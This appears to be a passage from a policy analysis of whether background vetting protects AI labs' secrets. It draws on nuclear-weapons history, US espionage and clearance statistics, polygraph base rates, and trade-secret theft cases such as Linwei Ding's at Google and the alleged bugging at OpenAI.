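The best-studied case is the atomic bomb. A chapter by MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* draws on the history of several weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its physicists already understood in some detail how a bomb should work. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner had advised a friend not to join, because he thought building a bomb would be easy once enough plutonium was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

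Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site. Much of the rest came from practical problems the physicists had underestimated. For example, they thought they could buy a gun from the military to fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was suitable and they had to design most of one themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill turned out to be just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

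Later nuclear programmes needed more than documents. The Soviet Union received plans from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, yet it took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, attributes this to skills that Soviet scientists had to reinvent. He adds that China reportedly gave Pakistan a blueprint and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982, with little effect on Pakistan's progress. In the United States, the new Livermore laboratory had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing.

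These cases do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry, and the Livermore designers were trying new designs and materials. There is also contrary evidence from a secret American experiment, in which three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons designed one from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. However, they did not have to build it, and much of the trouble at Los Alamos arose during building. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it.

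### How far the bomb comparison holds for AI

The comparison with nuclear weapons secrets is weakest for knowledge that a lab has turned into code. A bomb blueprint describes an object that someone still has to machine and assemble from difficult materials, whereas a thief with suitable chips can run stolen training code. The thief may have to adapt the code to different hardware, but can find many of the mistakes through small experiments that finish in hours or days. Weapons designers had to learn from a limited number of test explosions.

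Skills also become easier to transfer as people build them into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. AI researchers already build most of their systems on open-source software, so a thief can get much of the routine skill by downloading free software.

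The comparison is stronger for the largest training runs, which cost too much to repeat often. Someone has to judge whether a method that worked on a small model will also work on a huge one, or whether a run that is going badly will recover. American weapons designers relied on similar judgement and took about ten years to train. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 fully trained designers. A lab's knowledge of its failed experiments may also be spread across many people and partly unwritten, so one researcher is unlikely to take all of it away.

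How much the need for tacit knowledge slows a thief depends on what the thief can already do. An established AI lab is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1945, because it already has chips, data and engineers who have trained large models. By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had models that were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly allow that a country can gain skills relevant to building nuclear bombs from civilian nuclear power or other military technologies. Tacit knowledge therefore gives a lab the least protection against its most capable rivals, who could also do the most with its secrets. A capable rival may need only a one-sentence description to use a secret as simple as the Chinchilla result.

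For a longer recipe, even a modest delay has some value. If a secret is useful for a year and a rival needs four months to make the stolen version work, the rival benefits for eight months instead of twelve. By causing this delay, tacit knowledge lowers *H*, the harm from a leak, and therefore the most that vetting could save.

Tacit knowledge also gives rivals a reason to pursue people instead of documents. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers about the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from someone who had worked there. One physicist in Washington hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. More recently, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators, according to Dennis. An AI company can acquire tacit knowledge openly by offering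 a researcher a job, and if no one person knows the whole method, it can try to hire several members of the same team.

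## How well does vetting identify people who will betray a secret?

Vetting is poor at picking out the few people who will betray a secret. The best evidence comes from the United States government, which has tried since the early Cold War to predict which of its staff will do so. This evidence covers spies and leakers, not people who take a lawful job with a competitor.

### Spies who already had clearances

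*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, such as leaking or breaking export laws. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, and relied mainly on public sources. At least 138 of the 209, about two-thirds, held a clearance when they began. Of the 62 who did not, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information.

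These figures do not show how often vetting fails, because Herbig could not count the would-be spies whom investigators rejected or who never applied. A clearance also gives people access to secrets worth selling, so most spies would have one even if vetting worked well.

Known spies are also very rare. Among the people in Herbig's study who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held clearances, or between one and two a year. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that about 5.4 million people were eligible for classified information or sensitive jobs in October 2022. If the number was similar in earlier years, there was fewer than one known case a year for every million people. The rate may be low because vetting works, because very few people would ever spy, or because many spies are never caught.

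Routine checks do not seem to have caught many of the known spies. For those who began after 1990, Herbig found 107 mentions of how the authorities detected them, of which 62 were of surveillance or tips. Suspicious polygraph results and financial analysis were grouped with captured documents and discoveries during other criminal cases in a miscellaneous category, which had 18 mentions in total. However, the authorities often conceal how they catch spies.

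Of the 207 spies for whom Herbig could establish how they were recruited or whether they volunteered, 120 volunteered. A volunteer may have no suspicious contacts for an investigator to find until he approaches a foreign government. Friends or relatives recruited another 30, and an investigator looking for ties to foreign officials could easily miss those spies too.

Investigators sometimes have relevant information and discount it. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union plans from Los Alamos, had belonged to the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain. British security officers had a report of his communist politics but cleared him for atomic research in 1941. He began spying that year.

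Ana Montes left investigators much less to find. A fellow graduate student recruited her to spy for Cuba, and in 1985 the two women travelled there on false passports for intelligence training, which included practice polygraph tests. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years, until her arrest in 2001.

### Whom the government turns away

The government refuses few clearances, though it publishes no reliable overall rate. In fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810, or 0.22%, according to Jones's guide for job seekers, *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. Those cases include other vetting decisions besides clearances, so 0.22% is only a rough indication of the clearance refusal rate.

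Denial rates differ greatly between agencies. In 2014 the NSA reported denying 9.2% of clearances and the FBI 0.1%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). The FBI was not necessarily less strict, because it may drop unsuitable applicants earlier and not count them as clearance denials, as Jones explains.

The data also contain serious errors. More than 60% of the clearance statistics that GAO checked for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. One intelligence agency reported deciding 839 top-secret cases for contractors, but its own records showed 142.

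Investigators mostly find money problems, because debts show up in a credit report and loyalty to another country often leaves no record. Jones cites a Pentagon letter about 486 contractor employees who were denied clearances in 2017. Financial concerns contributed to 378 of the denials and foreign influence to 33, while the published list of reasons does not include allegiance to the United States. But among the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, divided loyalties were the main motive almost as often as money (24 people compared with 25).

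The same letter suggests that full investigations find problems that quick checks miss. Of the 486 people, 165 had received interim access while their investigations continued. In 151 of these cases, the full investigation found a problem that the applicant had not disclosed and the initial checks had missed. A lab that relies on a quick check before hiring would probably miss many similar problems.

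Still, refusing an applicant over unpaid debts does not show that the government has caught a spy. Most people refused for this reason might have kept every secret they learned. The government cannot find out, because it never gives them access to any.

### Why most of the people a screen flags are loyal

Suppose 2,000 researchers know valuable secrets and four of them would betray one. Suppose also that a screen catches 60% of the betrayers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones.

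On average, the screen flags 2.4 of the four betrayers and misses 1.6. It also flags 5% of the 1,996 loyal researchers, or about 100 people. The lab therefore has a list of about 102 names, and each person on it has about a 1 in 43 chance of being a betrayer.

More generally, let *b* be the share of researchers who would betray a secret, *s* the share of betrayers the screen catches, and *f* the share of loyal researchers it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is a betrayer is

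*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Changing one assumption at a time gives these averages:

| Assumptions | Betrayers flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Betrayers missed | Chance that a flagged person is a betrayer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 2.4 | 100 | 1.6 | 2.3% |
| Screen catches 90% of betrayers | 3.6 | 100 | 0.4 | 3.5% |
| Screen wrongly flags 1% of loyal staff | 2.4 | 20 | 1.6 | 11% |
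| 40 betrayers instead of four | 24 | 98 | 16 | 20% |
| One betrayer instead of four | 0.6 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.6% |

Almost everyone a screen flags will be loyal, even if the screen catches nearly every betrayer. Reducing false alarms would help a lot, but labs usually do this by ignoring weaker warning signs, so they miss more betrayers.

Four betrayers in 2,000 is far above the known rate among cleared Americans, which is one case per million people a year. At that rate, a group of 2,000 would produce one spy every 500 years. AI researchers may be under more pressure from foreign states than the average clearance holder, and the known cases leave out spies who were never caught. But if the true rate were close to the known one, the lab would flag about 100 loyal people and almost certainly catch no spies.

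The rate would be higher if "betrayal" included careless or friendly disclosure, but a background check does little to help a lab identify who is likely to talk too freely.

A screen with these odds can still reduce risk. If the lab withheld its secrets from everyone on the list, the chance that a given researcher with access would betray the lab would fall from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 1,200. But if all the remaining researchers knew the same secret, a single betrayer could reveal it. The chance that the screen catches all four betrayers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%, assuming it catches or misses each one independently.

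Vetting does more good when fewer people know the secret. Suppose the lab tells only 50 of the 2,000 researchers, chosen at random. Without vetting, the chance that at least one of them will betray the secret is about 10%. The screen lowers it to about 4% and wrongly flags only two or three of the 50, few enough for the lab to investigate each one carefully.

Careful investigation matters because a flag alone is weak evidence. If investigators looked into all 102 people on the original list, they might clear 95% of the loyal ones and correctly identify 80% of the betrayers. About five loyal people and two betrayers would then remain under suspicion, which is a much fairer basis for a decision than the original list. But the two stages together would catch only 48% of the betrayers, and the lab would have to pay for 102 investigations.

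### The polygraph

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the same problem in the government's use of lie detectors. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is higher than the council thought real polygraph screening could achieve, and close to that of the screen in the lab example.

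If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees would fail it too. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

The evidence for the polygraph's accuracy is also weak. The council relied on 57 studies, most of which used mock crimes and all of which tested whether people were lying about a specific incident. A question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an employee asked in a general screening whether she has ever revealed classified information may not be sure what counts. People can also train themselves to alter the responses the machine measures, and the spies with the most reason to do so may have a foreign government to teach them, as Montes did.

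The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on it to screen employees. If they did use it, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not to dismissal. That approach has worked at least once. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. Herbig reports that the result prompted surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him in November 1996. By then he had given the Russians the names and assignments of all the CIA trainees he had worked with.

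The council's review is more than twenty years old, but its arithmetic applies to any screening method of similar accuracy. A lab that used software to flag unusual behaviour among its researchers would also have to sort through a long list of mostly loyal people.

### Why a check goes out of date

A background investigation examines a person's past, so it cannot detect a motive that arises later. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, held a top-secret clearance as a defence contractor in Hawaii. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information that included plans for nuclear war. He had to report contacts with foreign nationals, but he listed her under a masculine version of her name. He was sentenced to more than seven years in prison.

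Many of the people in Herbig's study began spying during a difficult period. In the six months beforehand, 68 of the 209 were having trouble with debt, 20 had started an affair and 19 had gone through a separation or divorce. These are probably undercounts, because public sources often leave out such details. But loyal people also have debts and divorces, and Herbig did not compare the spies with colleagues who kept their secrets. A lab that treated every divorce as a warning sign would flag many loyal people.

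Grievances can also build up at work. Disgruntlement played some part for 20 of the 67 people who began after 1990 and was the main motive for ten. An employer may be better placed than a government investigator to notice a grievance, especially when it has just passed someone over for promotion.

Coercion is much rarer in the study. It was the main motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody who began later. This gives some reason to doubt that threats against relatives abroad often lead to espionage. However, the study covers only American citizens, and foreign researchers at AI labs are more likely to have close family living under the government that wants their secrets.

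A person may also betray secrets after leaving the job the government vetted them for. Ten people in the study relied on their memory of classified information they could no longer access. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote down secrets from memory for people he believed were Russian agents but who worked for the FBI. Nicholson kept spying from prison. Between 2006 and 2008, a decade after he lost his access, he passed information to the Russians through his son, and they paid $47,000 for it. Few algorithmic secrets would keep their value for ten years, but a researcher who leaves a lab can remember plenty that is still useful a few months later.

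Continuous vetting is meant to catch problems that arise after hiring, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. All national security staff are now enrolled, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce*. The Performance Accountability Council reports that 78% of the wider workforce it plans to cover was enrolled by June 2026. Its progress report gives enrolment figures and missed deadlines, but not how many serious threats the checks found or missed. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting were limiting its effectiveness.

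Following up alerts also takes investigators' time. The number of unfinished background investigations at DCSA grew from 101,000 to 121,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of this work. GAO put the whole clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018, partly because the government had no adequate way to measure the quality of its investigations.

### Benefits that are hard to measure

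Supporters of vetting can reply that it is also meant to deter people from betraying secrets. Some people with something to hide will never apply for a job that requires a thorough investigation, and some employees will resist temptation because they expect to be caught. The National Research Council thought that even the polygraph probably deterred some people and led others to confess, because these effects depend on whether people believe the test works. But managers who believe in vetting can become careless about other security measures, and fear of being falsely accused can put off good applicants.

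Vetting can also reveal a weakness before a foreign agent exploits it. If a researcher tells her lab about a gambling debt, nobody can blackmail her by threatening to tell the lab, and the lab can help her or move her to less sensitive work. She is likely to disclose it only if she expects to keep her job, so if a lab dismisses people for admitting problems, others will learn to hide theirs.

Clear reporting duties may help colleagues speak up, although the government's experience is discouraging. In a 1994 poll sponsored by PERSEREC, Americans were evenly split on whether they would immediately report a colleague for breaking security rules or first try to persuade the colleague to stop. Cleared employees have a duty to report such behaviour, but PERSEREC found that they very rarely did. In later focus groups, people said they would report something serious if it was clearly connected to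 security. A lab might therefore get more reports by asking staff to watch for specific acts, such as keeping confidential training documents at home, than by asking them to report drinking or marital trouble.

Herbig found that 37% of the people who began spying before 1980 continued for at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990. Better monitoring may have shortened spies' careers. But the data omit recent spies who have not yet been caught, and they could be the ones who last longest. To measure deterrence directly, researchers would have to count betrayals at similar workplaces with and without vetting, and most betrayals might never be discovered.

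### When the vetting files are stolen

Background investigators collect the information that a foreign intelligence service would want when choosing whom to approach. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen records from its background investigation databases. They took the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people, according to the 446th Airlift Wing's *OPM announces steps to protect workers from cyber threats*. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners.

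The records also covered people's families and acquaintances, health, finances and criminal history (Grand Forks Air Force Base, *OPM acts to protect federal workers, others from cyber threats*). Some included fingerprints and findings from investigators' interviews. The government was still notifying the people affected that September (OPM, 2015).

A lab that vetted its researchers this thoroughly would hold far fewer files, but each would be about someone with valuable knowledge. A thief could look up who was in debt, who had a sick parent in China and who had admitted to an affair. The lab could limit the damage by recording only its decision and destroying the supporting details, though it would then have less to compare later checks against. It could also leave the files with the government, but the OPM theft shows that they would not necessarily be safer there.

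## What do the known theft cases show?

Cases of spies with clearances are an imperfect guide to theft at AI labs, because most of those spies stole government secrets for foreign states. But prosecutors have usually accused engineers at AI and chip companies of taking secrets to a new employer or to their own start-up. Most of these engineers seem to have had ordinary records when they were hired, so a background check then would probably have changed little.

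### What prosecutors must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, the broader of which is theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, sets out the elements of this crime. The defendant must have knowingly taken, copied, passed on or received a trade secret without permission. He must also have intended someone other than the owner to benefit, and known or intended that the owner would be harmed. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

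Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. A private company in China does not count as the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for theft, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

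Both crimes can cover information that someone remembers. The legal definition of a trade secret applies however the information is stored, and Ding's indictment lists communicating a secret alongside downloading and photocopying it. In principle, a researcher who memorises a training recipe and explains it to a rival commits the same crime as one who emails it. But the House committee report on the 1996 law warned against prosecuting people for using the general knowledge and skill they gain at work.

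The line between a trade secret and a researcher's own experience is hard to draw in AI research. Suppose a researcher joins a rival and advises a colleague to drop an experiment because she remembers that it failed at her old lab. She may have disclosed a trade secret, or she may just have used her experience. To convict her, prosecutors would have to identify the secret and prove that she passed it on and meant someone to benefit at her old lab's expense. Without a document, a recording or a cooperative witness, they would have little evidence to show a jury. Robert Hoffman, the retired submarine specialist, was easier to convict because he gave his secrets to people who worked for the FBI.

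### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California at 23, earned a master's degree there and worked for two American chip-design firms, according to The Wire China. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. He signed an agreement to keep the company's secrets and avoid outside work that overlapped with its business.

Three years later, between May 2022 and May 2023, he moved more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied the contents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Much of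 this was hardware design, which RAND's definition of algorithmic secrets excludes, and there was far too much material to memorise.

Less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, for about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for running AI supercomputers. In one document, Zhisuan cited its experience with Google's platform and said it only needed to "replicate and upgrade it". Ding never told Google about either company.

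Google's monitoring caught Ding over a smaller theft, when he uploaded more files on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. A Google investigator questioned him six days later. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office in California while he was in China, including on the day the investigator questioned him. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

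Google already had many of the controls that a lab might adopt against insiders. It logged file transfers, compared badge scans with login locations, restricted these documents to staff who worked on the subject, and limited network access for employees travelling in China. If Google had searched Ding's full history on 8 December, it would have exposed him three weeks sooner. But he had made the main uploads by May, so only a system that recognised the PDFs as Google documents would have prevented most of the loss.

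In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said the theft was for China's benefit. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 he wanted to make money from the Chinese government.

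Ding's presentation citing Chinese AI policy, his application to a Chinese talent programme and his company's plan to sell to government agencies all dated from November and December 2023. The dates mattered because he had made the main uploads months earlier. Adams and Brown (2026) write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof that a theft was meant to help a foreign government.

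Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller also reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered. A penalty of that size may not deter someone who hopes to found a valuable company.

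A background investigator in 2019 would have found a Chinese engineer with a good degree and steady jobs, like many others in Silicon Valley. Later checks could have found much more, including a five-month stay in China and two undeclared company roles. "Outside activities" fits his conduct best of the thirteen headings in the government's clearance guidelines, but an investigator would have found nothing to act on under that heading when Google hired him.

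### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, in July 2025, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, but have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or espionage. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

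According to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September. It was hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television. Executives often discussed confidential research and strategy in the room, and the defendant, Alfozan, had no authority to join those meetings. Office cameras had shown him near the room on several earlier dates.

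Prosecutors say they later found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many included discussion of "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that prosecutors also say he had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

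The evidence for the alleged foreign link is mainly messages. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, and that the royal wanted him to join a Saudi AI initiative. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

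None of this proves that he was recording for Saudi Arabia, because an engineer can plan to take a job abroad without spying for his future employer. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Judge Alex Tse, who had at first refused him bail, released him on a $1 million bond in November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors argue that their investigation is unfinished and have asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on the request was due on 3 December. Jury selection is scheduled for 20 January.

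To prove the interception charge, prosecutors do not have to show that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret, or whom the recordings were meant to help. Those questions divided the judge and jury in Ding's case.

Alfozan had worked at Meta, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, and OpenAI could have learned this when it hired him. He is a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, and a check on outside interests might have found this if he already held the role. OpenAI could not have searched his private messages. A ban on foreign staff would have kept him out in 2025, but perhaps not for long. 凤凰网 reported that his lawyer told the court he held a green card and was weeks away from citizenship.

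OpenAI had already barred him from the meetings, so if the allegations are true, he got around a limit on access. Regular searches of meeting rooms would address that kind of evasion more directly than a background check would. OpenAI's staff found the recorder about two days after they believe it was installed, but the recordings from throughout September suggest that earlier eavesdropping went unnoticed.

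### Engineers at Apple, TSMC and Samsung

Apple's secret self-driving car project led to three similar cases within about ten months. In April 2018 Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer, came back from paternity leave and told his manager he was quitting to join a Chinese carmaker. The manager thought he was being evasive and alerted Apple's security staff. They found that his downloads had surged and that cameras had recorded him carrying equipment out of the building at night. The FBI arrested him at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China, and he pleaded guilty in 2022.

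Weibao Wang left the project the same month. Prosecutors say he had accepted a job with the American arm of a Chinese company more than four months earlier without telling Apple. Apple reviewed its logs after he left, and FBI agents then found the project's source code at his home. He flew to China that night. In January 2019, a colleague reported a third engineer, Jizhong Chen, for taking photographs in the project's workspace. Prosecutors say Chen had more than 2,000 confidential files on a personal computer and had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor.

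About 5,000 Apple employees knew about the project in 2018, according to the FBI's complaint against Zhang, and about 2,700 of them could open at least one of its databases. Three accused thieves among 5,000 people is about 1 in 1,700 in less than a year, hundreds of times the known rate of spying among cleared Americans. The comparison is rough, because two of the three have not been convicted and this project had an unusual number of cases, but it suggests that taking files to a new job is far more common than espionage. A lab would find it hard to screen for the motive, since wanting a better job is normal.

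Many people had access to the car project's secrets, but secrets shared with fewer people can leak too. In 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC noticed unusual access to its files during routine monitoring. Prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, an equipment supplier, along with engineers who still worked at TSMC. They accused him of getting his old colleagues to share details of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process, and of photographing those details. A background check would probably not flag a friendship between former colleagues.

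The South Korean case is closer to a leak from memory. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker. They said one researcher had, years earlier, copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand before joining CXMT. Software that monitors downloads would not detect someone copying from a screen by hand.

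### The cases compared

The last column of this table is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | Files or memory? | What gave the person away | What was knowable at hiring | What would probably have helped most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, Google (convicted of theft) | Files | An upload from China, then news of his start-up | Chinese national with an American degree and steady jobs | Monitoring that recognised the disguised files |
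| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Recordings of speech | Staff found the recorder | Saudi national who had worked at Meta; perhaps his investment role | Searches of meeting rooms |
| Zhang, Apple (pleaded guilty) | Files and equipment | His manager's suspicion when he resigned | No publicly known warning sign | Limits on access and bulk downloads |
| Wang, Apple (alleged) | Files, including source code | A review of logs after he left | No publicly known warning sign | A review of logs before he left |
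| Chen, Apple (alleged) | Files and photographs | A colleague's report | No publicly known warning sign | Blocks on copying to personal devices |
| TSMC engineers (alleged) | Photographs of documents | Unusual access to files | No publicly known warning sign | Monitoring and tighter access |
| Samsung researcher (alleged) | Handwritten notes | A criminal investigation years later | No publicly known warning sign | Dividing the process so that few people could see all of it |

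Monitoring or access limits look more useful than a check at hiring in every case except perhaps Alfozan's, where physical security would have been most useful. In each case the person had left, was planning to leave, or was helping someone who had left, though Alfozan's plans are only alleged. A lab could therefore learn more by reviewing an employee's downloads when they resign than by investigating their past. The review would need to happen before their last day and cover a year or more, since Ding began copying 19 months before he resigned.

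Two of Apple's cases began with a tip from a manager or colleague. Government employees with security clearances rarely report one another, but these tips were about specific behaviour connected to security or a resignation. In Ding's case, a colleague helped him hide his absence, although nothing in the indictment suggests that the colleague knew about the theft.

Earlier vetting might have helped in a case involving missile technology. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets after transferring more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. That is almost four times Ding's sentence. Prosecutors said Gong had applied to Chinese government talent programmes between 2014 and 2022, before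 the company hired him. A government investigator might have discovered those applications, but an ordinary employer probably would not have unless Gong disclosed them.

### Leaks that never reach court

Every case in the table left a copy, whether a file, a photograph, a recording or a notebook. This may reflect how investigators catch people more than how secrets usually leak, since a conversation rarely leaves evidence to show a jury.

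Suppose insiders leak 100 secrets by copying them and 100 by talking. If prosecutors bring cases over half of the copied secrets but only 2% of the spoken ones, they will bring 52 cases, and 50 of those will involve copying. Someone who read only the court records would conclude that talking accounts for 4% of leaks, when it accounts for half. At those rates, seven cases picked at random would all involve copying about three-quarters of the time. The seven cases in the table are therefore almost no evidence that leaks by word of mouth are rare.

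The sample is biased in other ways too. Thieves who get caught may be more careless than those who don't. Ding, for example, pitched his start-up at an investor conference while he still worked for Google. Companies may prefer to fire someone quietly or to sue, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI has done, so some thefts never become criminal cases. American authorities have also looked especially hard for theft that benefits China, so the number of Chinese defendants doesn't measure how likely a Chinese researcher is to steal. Nobody has compared these engineers with the thousands of colleagues who had similar backgrounds and took nothing.

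As with Herbig's spies, the cases leave out anyone whom vetting turned away. They show that someone with a clean record at hiring can commit a large theft a few years later, and that good monitoring can miss a theft for more than a year. They cannot show how often either happens at AI labs. Only Ding and Alfozan worked for companies that build leading AI models, and no court has found that either of them took a training recipe.

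The number of prosecutions will not be a good measure of whether security is improving. If labs get better at blocking and tracing copies, insiders who plan ahead will have more reason to rely on memory, and prosecutions could fall even if just as many secrets were getting out.

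## How much know-how leaves a lab without any theft?

A lab can lose much of its technical lead without anyone stealing anything. Researchers change jobs and talk to friends, and companies publish papers. Rivals study released products, train on their outputs or make the same discoveries themselves. Vetting affects only job moves and conversation, and only slightly. The more know-how spreads in these ways, the higher the chance (*q*) that a rival would soon have learned a secret anyway, and the less vetting can protect.

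### Job moves and conversation

When a researcher joins a rival, the new employer gets her skill and judgement along with whatever she remembers. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut studied this in the chip industry in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They used patent citations to trace where companies had built on important semiconductor patents, and compared this with where the inventors had gone to work. They found that knowledge tended to stay within certain regions, Silicon Valley above all, and that engineers who moved between firms helped spread it there. Patents are public, so the study is better evidence that engineers help a new employer use an idea than that they give away secrets.

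Senior AI researchers often change employers. John Schulman left OpenAI, which he co-founded, for Anthropic in August 2024, then joined a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, about six months later. Trapit Bansal, an early contributor to OpenAI's reasoning models, joined Meta in June 2025. Some go to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent named Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December.

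Labs also gain know-how by hiring researchers from other labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the labs with the most money often do this. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

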